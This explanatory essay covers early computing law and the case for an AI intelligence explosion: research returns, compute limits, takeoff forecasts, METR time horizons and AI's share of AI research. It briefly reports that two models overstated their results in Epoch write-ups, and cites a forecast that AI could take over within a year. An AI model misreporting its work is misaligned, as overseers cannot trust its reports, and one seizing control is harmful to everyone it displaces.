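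American hacking law shows that an early rule can also go wrong when it leaves a key term undefined and is later extended. Congress passed its first computer crime statute in 1984. A committee report cited *WarGames*, a film from the year before in which a teenager with a home computer nearly starts a nuclear war. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act followed in 1986. It punished people who used a computer "without authorization" or exceeded their permitted access, but it did not define authorization. This mattered little at first, because the Act mostly protected government and bank computers. Later amendments extended it to practically every machine on the internet, which let prosecutors argue that breaking a website's terms of use was a federal crime. The Supreme Court ruled out the broadest readings only in 2021, in the case of a policeman who had looked up a number plate for money.

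Computers arrived gradually enough to give every government time to prepare, but governments used that time very differently. In 1973 an American government committee recommended principles much like the European ones. Congress applied them to federal agencies the following year but left out most private companies. By 2025 the United States still had no general privacy law for business. Sweden and the United States had similar warnings about computers, so lack of time cannot explain the difference. Companies that profited from personal data lobbied hard against a federal law, and they had far more to lose by the 2000s than in 1974.

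### Choices that became hard to reverse

Some decisions about computing left much less time to prepare than computing as a whole did. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the system adopted in 1983 allows about 4.3 billion of them, which seemed ample for a research network. Engineers foresaw a shortage by the early 1990s and had a successor ready by 1998. The central stock of old addresses ran out in 2011, yet in 2025 only about half of Google's users connected to it with the new kind. Hardly anyone opposed the change, but each network gained little by going first, much like the factory owners whose old buildings still worked.

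Tracking cookies had defenders as well. A cookie is a small file that a website leaves in a visitor's browser. A Netscape engineer invented it in 1994 so that sites could remember things such as the contents of a shopping basket. Advertising companies soon realised that by placing adverts on thousands of sites, they could use the same cookie to follow a person between them. In February 1997 the engineers who write the internet's technical standards told browser makers to block such cookies unless the user agreed. Netscape and Microsoft left them on, and a large industry grew up around them. In 2020 Google promised to remove them from Chrome, the most popular browser, within two years. After repeated delays and objections from advertisers and competition regulators, it dropped the plan in 2024. Tracking cookies had been easiest to restrict during a period of perhaps three years in the 1990s,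 when only a few per cent of the world's people had ever been online.

Section 230 is the most disputed of these early choices. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy legally responsible for what its users posted because it removed some of their messages. A company that never checked posts would have been safer. Congress responded within a year by passing Section 230 as part of a larger telecommunications law. Under it, websites would not count as the publisher of other people's words, and they could remove material without losing that protection. This was a quick and sensible fix for 1996. Facebook began in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, and both could grow to billions of users without facing a lawsuit over each defamatory post.

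Politicians in both American parties have since wanted to change the law, some because they think sites remove too little and others because they think sites remove too much. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, since the rule was easy to write in 1996, when nobody could know what it would come to protect, and has become risky to adjust. In March 2018 Congress passed a narrow exception for sites that knowingly help sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist closed its personal ads throughout the United States, including those of people who were only looking for a date.

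## How could progress in AI become explosive?

People did nearly all the research behind the long run of doublings in computer chips. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines could do such research. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote, in a passage Ord quotes, that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

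That word was too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The loop Good identified can therefore slow down as well as explode, depending on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

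### A research workforce that improves itself

Chan and colleagues describe a loop that could start with AI far less capable than Good's machine. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce builds AI systems that are faster, cheaper to run or more skilled, and these enlarge the workforce again.

AI could make the AI research workforce enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading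 companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Better software would let the same chips support still more AI workers. The price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of that came from better chips. A fully automated workforce could therefore grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

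AI can help design chips too, but manufacturing them and building data centres takes years, whereas a company can deploy better software almost at once. The fast version of the argument therefore depends on whether software improvements alone could cause explosive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off such progress. The difference now may be that machines could do nearly all of the work.

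Four things could slow or stop the loop. New ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them.

### Do new ideas get harder to find?

In chip-making, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Whether a growing workforce can overcome this depends on the returns to research effort, which are roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. If the returns are 1.5, each doubling of effort therefore produces more than enough labour for the next, and progress speeds up. If they are 0.8, each doubling produces too little, and progress slows down.

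Economists express the same idea with an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The equation then reduces to Ord's growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

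As before, the doublings get shorter only if the exponent on A is above 1.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Each is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the returns are 2.

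Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and whose central estimates of the returns range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate then rises in proportion to A^0.39, so each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

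By then the software would be about 360 times better, compared with 14 times better if the pace had stayed constant. The equation would reach infinity about two months later. But Chan and colleagues accept that the returns must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

The 17-month estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If λ is 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but growth models usually keep λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves the returns unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32. The starting pace matters just as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress. The pooled result implies one doubling every nine months, and starting from that pace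 instead of one doubling every 4.5 months would lengthen the 17 months to 34.

Progress may also not accelerate at all. Two of the three estimates from Ho and Whitfill have 90 per cent ranges that extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38, and an earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83. During the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, researchers gained computing power as well as colleagues, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates also leave out most improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Returns a little above 1 seem most likely, but a value below 1 would not be surprising.

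### Would experiments run short of computing power?

AI researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as everything else. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, labour can replace computing power, so an explosion could continue on a fixed stock of chips. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which makes labour and computing power complements. Millions of extra researchers would then soon lack the computing power to test their ideas.

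More efficient software does not solve the problem in the second case. Suppose a company can afford 100 useful experiments a month, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. It could now run 1,000 experiments of the old size. But the same improvement lets it train a model that is effectively ten times larger, and if the company can learn what will work in that model only from proportionally larger experiments, it is back to 100 a month.

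Chan and colleagues think the evidence doesn't yet show which case is closer to the truth. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and an automated workforce might get better at this. But some good ideas only prove useful at scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when it uses little.

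Training data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. Developers have partly overcome this in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds. AI research suits this method because an AI agent can change some code and quickly measure the effect. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive.

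An explosion might therefore be lopsided, producing AI that far surpasses people at mathematics and programming but not at everything else. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### What if some tasks resist automation?

If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly, while people took as long as ever over the remaining tenth, the project would finish ten times sooner. Making the AI faster wouldn't help any further. Progress could speed up again only if AI took over some of the remaining tenth. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

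Tadepalli builds this problem into a model of AI research. He objects that the standard equation treats all research labour as interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. An explosion can happen in this model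 while people still do some of the work, provided that their share keeps shrinking quickly.

Tadepalli then estimates the returns for each kind of progress. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 per cent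 of the work left to people. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

The figure of 3.45 may be too generous because it is based on the assumption that time in real AI research is split between short and long tasks as it is in METR's collection, which according to Ord contains no task that takes a person more than 16 hours. A months-long research project with no agreed test of success could be much harder to automate than this pattern suggests.

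To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

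The outcome depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Yet published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

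### How short can each round get?

AI systems improve in rounds, whereas a growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In each round, a company trains a system, uses it to find better methods, and then has to apply those methods, often by training another system. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and argues that growth can head for infinity only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

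The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through a simple case in 1985. Computing speed doubles after two years, and AI does all the research needed for the next doubling. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish it in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because the waiting times shrink so fast that their total is finite. The gains don't shrink that fast, unlike those in the earlier example of the fizzling machines. Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a definite date only if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Times can shrink and still add up without limit, as they do if the rounds take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. Only finitely many rounds then fit before any given date.

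Real generation times probably have a minimum. Leading training runs can now take three months or more. Suppose, then, that no doubling in Solomonoff's example takes less than three months.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |

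With the minimum, speed no longer becomes infinite. Its growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, every year, compared with only about 40 per cent a year at the start. That is still far faster progress than any institution has dealt with.

Growth would be steady only if each round brought the same proportional gain. If the gains got larger, growth could stay faster than exponential even with rounds of fixed length. Progress can also be dangerous without growing faster than exponentially. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

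He expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth would speed up as AI shortened each round, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit. He thinks rounds probably have a minimum length because the quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this will probably stop helping after a while if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main training take months to apply, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

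Developers might avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further, or by making training more efficient so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their model of AI progress to include the training needed to apply software improvements, and the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff fell.

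All this makes it hard to recognise an explosion from early data. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but Ord shows that it need not reach infinity in a finite time. The measure could also mislead. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI system stopped making mistakes on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks, even if it couldn't learn new skills or produce original ideas as well as a person.

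### Can AI hurry experiments in the physical world?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that physical delays set a minimum time for developing new physical technology, which intelligence alone cannot shorten. For example, seeds take weeks to grow, and a clinical trial has to last long enough to show whether patients recover. He is mainly arguing against the idea that a superintelligent system could gain overwhelming power through new inventions within days or weeks.

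Luuk simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best hypothesis available, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one hypothesis in ten would work. An ordinary agent picks the best one a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses, so 19 per cent of its tests succeed. A far more intelligent agent picks the best one nine times in ten, so 91 per cent of its tests succeed and it makes discoveries nearly five times as fast. If hypotheses that work were much rarer, its advantage would approach ninefold but never exceed it.

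In the simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. The fixed time per test also largely leaves out ways a clever researcher might get around slow experiments, such as designing one that settles several questions or replacing some with computer simulations. Still, many physical experiments probably have a minimum length.

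That limit applies only weakly to AI research, since software experiments don't need crops or patients, and Luuk concedes that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error. His argument is stronger when applied to what would follow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up other technologies much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. AI could therefore change radically within a year or two while medicine and energy technology changed much less.

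### How long might a takeoff last?

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. Assuming that the more capable AI arrives by 2100, he gave a 10 per cent chance that this would take less than three months, 25 per cent less than a year, 50 per cent less than three years and 80 per cent less than ten years.

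Davidson gave lower odds of a fast passage for AI research alone. He expected AI to automate its own field early, so by the time it could do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research and speeding up progress. The passage is longer for AI research because it is counted from the earlier point when AI can do 20 per cent of that work. His best guess was that AI would go from matching professionals at everything to greatly surpassing them in less than a year, unless humanity chose to go slower.

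Davidson also distinguished what AI could do from what people would let it do. If AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, he expected their use to take about ten years to grow from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, because businesses take time to adopt new technology, workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. His best guess was that the matching growth in ability would take about three years.

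The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more recent set of odds. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, considered the time from when AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company to when it reaches superintelligence. He and his colleagues define a superintelligent system as one that, at nearly every cognitive task, has a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

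| Forecast | From | To | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023, whole economy | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson, 2023, AI research only | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do all of it | 10% | 30% |
| Lifland, 2025 | AI can do all coding at a leading AI company | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

The three rows are not directly comparable. The period Lifland estimates starts later than Davidson's, which makes it shorter, but also ends later, which makes it longer. His figures also include some personal judgement. With his chosen inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26 per cent chance that the period would last less than a year and a 43 per cent chance that it would last less than three. He raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy,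 and because researchers with plenty of automated labour might switch to work that needs fewer experiments.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading company would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was new evidence from METR on how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. They cite a simple model by Davidson that gives about a year until superintelligence if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

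These forecasts have changed too quickly to inspire much confidence. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for AI that could do all the coding was January 2030. In November, he and his colleagues expected a more advanced system in 2027. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the speed-up they later inferred from METR's evidence had less than a 4 per cent chance.

Other forecasters have also shortened their estimates, though not all by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

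## Has AI arrived gradually or suddenly so far?

Most of these forecasts extend past trends in AI. The trends differ for what AI systems can do, how many people use them, and how much they have changed the world. Abilities have grown very fast but fairly steadily. People have taken up AI faster than they took up earlier computers, although most use it lightly. The economic effects are small and have only begun to appear in national statistics.

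### The length of task AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, gives a record of AI abilities going back to 2019. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the time they took. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

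| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |

The time horizon of AI models grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. Growth was slower before that, since the average for 2019 to 2025 was a little under two doublings a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

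Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. By AI Impacts' method, that puts it less than three months ahead of the trend. If its horizon were 66 hours, the top of METR's range, it would still be only about 14 months ahead, and AI Impacts ignored leads of less than ten years. But the trend is so steep that hardly any advance could meet that threshold. To be ten years ahead, a model would need a horizon roughly 50 million times as long as its predecessor's.

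Much smaller departures from the trend have surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor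 of 2.3.

In November METR published a new round of measurements that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

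### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

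Solutions to famous open problems followed within weeks. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Many other results had depended on this assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and reported using the company's model Claude. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which reports the announcement, calls the hypothesis perhaps the most important unresolved problem in mathematics. On 2 December Anthropic posted a short paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026).

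Steady improvement can produce a burst like this. Suppose a student's ability rises from zero by 10 points a year, and every question on an exam needs an ability of between 50 and 60. The student scores nothing for five years, then gets full marks in the sixth. A famous open problem is like an exam with one question, because half a proof usually earns no credit. Scores on FrontierMath had been climbing for 14 months by the autumn, but someone who judged AI only by famous open problems would have seen little progress before then.

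Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in much of computing, shows how large the resulting jump can be. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Between 1969 and 2024 researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.3713, but it had already reached 2.3755 by 1990. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that it can go no lower. That drop equals about 11 years of progress at the average rate from 1969 to 2024, or nearly a thousand years at the rate from 1990 to 2024.

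Mathematics therefore advanced in a real jump, even if the AI systems' ability grew smoothly. The threshold explanation fits the order of events but is hard to test, because nobody has a scale for how difficult an unsolved problem is. The timing of publication also made the results look more sudden. On 24 November alone, OpenAI released its proof about matrix multiplication and solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Some of the autumn's results came from models that the public could not use, so people inside the companies had seen more of the progress leading up to them.

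### How much AI research AI now does

In March 2026 AI completed 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August the share was 26 per cent, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI also wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

It is hard to tell from two points where the first trend will level off. A logistic curve through them passes 90 per cent in about January 2027 if the ceiling is 100 per cent, but if the ceiling is 30 per cent, the rise is almost over.

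OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Even so, the median researcher in an OpenAI survey would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

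*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a harder test, in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

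Epoch's result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent. Much research work is writing code, starting runs and checking them, and AI could do most of that while people still supplied nearly all the important ideas. Inventing a method may be one of the tasks that are hard to automate and hold back the rest. One experiment on one method cannot show how long it will stay hard to automate, particularly as the models tested were no longer the newest.

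#### Has AI progress sped up?

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing whether its AI development had sped up. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is an index combining many test scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

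The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. It gave little weight to Anthropic employees' guesses that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

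Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would have shown competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI released richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports.

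A one-off step and a lasting acceleration can look alike for a few months. After a step, progress continues from a higher level at its old rate, whereas after an acceleration it stays at the new rate or keeps speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. He thinks the newer, unreleased models that METR saw rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is some evidence against a single step, but it comes from one company over a short period, and the difference between the estimates is well within METR's range of error.

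The writer Ramez Naam offers other explanations for the acceleration in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Naam also argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. By early 2026, the best model could complete METR's four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. He calculates that on real work, AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Forecasters had expected some gap, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor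 of three or four unexplained.

A 33-fold gap alone would mean a delay of only about two years at one doubling every 4.7 months. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early by a growing margin.

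### How many people use AI

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI about two years after the launch of ChatGPT. They also found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, people took up generative AI at work faster than they had taken up the personal computer. Overall use outpaced both the computer and the internet by an even wider margin.

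The number of users is a poor measure of how much people rely on AI, because they could try ChatGPT for free on phones they already owned. In late 2024, AI assisted with between 1 and 7 per cent of all American working hours.

By May 2026, 62 per cent of American adults reported using generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly 90 per cent of users used it every week, but only about a quarter, or about 15 per cent of adults, used it every day. If the surveys are comparable, growth in the share of adults using it has already slowed, from 45 percentage points in the first two years to about 17 in the next year and a half. Two surveys show use at work still rising towards 50 per cent, while a third shows a fall.

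Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on what counts as use. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025. Five times as many European firms used it for any business purpose. European adoption was roughly flat from 2021 to 2023 and has more than doubled since. In another survey, conducted in mid-2026, executives in seven countries expected little further spread. On balance, only 4 per cent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

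Employers' attitudes seem to have a large effect on whether workers use AI. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent of workers in the six European countries surveyed. Nearly all of that gap disappears once Bick and colleagues account for differences in jobs, industries and company size, and for whether employers encourage workers to use AI.

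#### The economic effects so far

American workers report that AI saves them time equal to 2.3 per cent of all working hours, up from 1.4 per cent in late 2024. Both figures include people who don't use AI and so save nothing. Users alone save about 5 per cent of their hours, or roughly two hours in a 40-hour week.

Bick and colleagues also find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. In the United States, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025. This doesn't prove that AI caused the extra growth, since well-run industries may both grow faster and adopt new technology sooner. But European industries that now use a lot of AI had no clear advantage in productivity growth between 2015 and 2019, which is some evidence against that explanation.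 The researchers find no clear effect on employment.

If the link between AI and productivity is real, AI has shown up in the productivity statistics sooner than computers did. Firms could still take years to reorganise enough to get most of the benefit.

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than these effects. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this without any company speeding up, if the faster-growing company's share of the total rises. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share was rising. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, while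 another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

### Two ways to read the record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will arrive about as slowly as those of electricity or computers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates invention, which produces a capable model, from innovation, which turns it into a product, and diffusion, as people learn to use the product and adapt their work to it. Good test scores show progress in invention but may be weak evidence of progress in the other two. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that on a given day fewer than 1 per cent of people on the free version of ChatGPT had been using its reasoning models, which work through a problem before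 answering. O'Reilly reports that Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an example of how far use lags behind ability.

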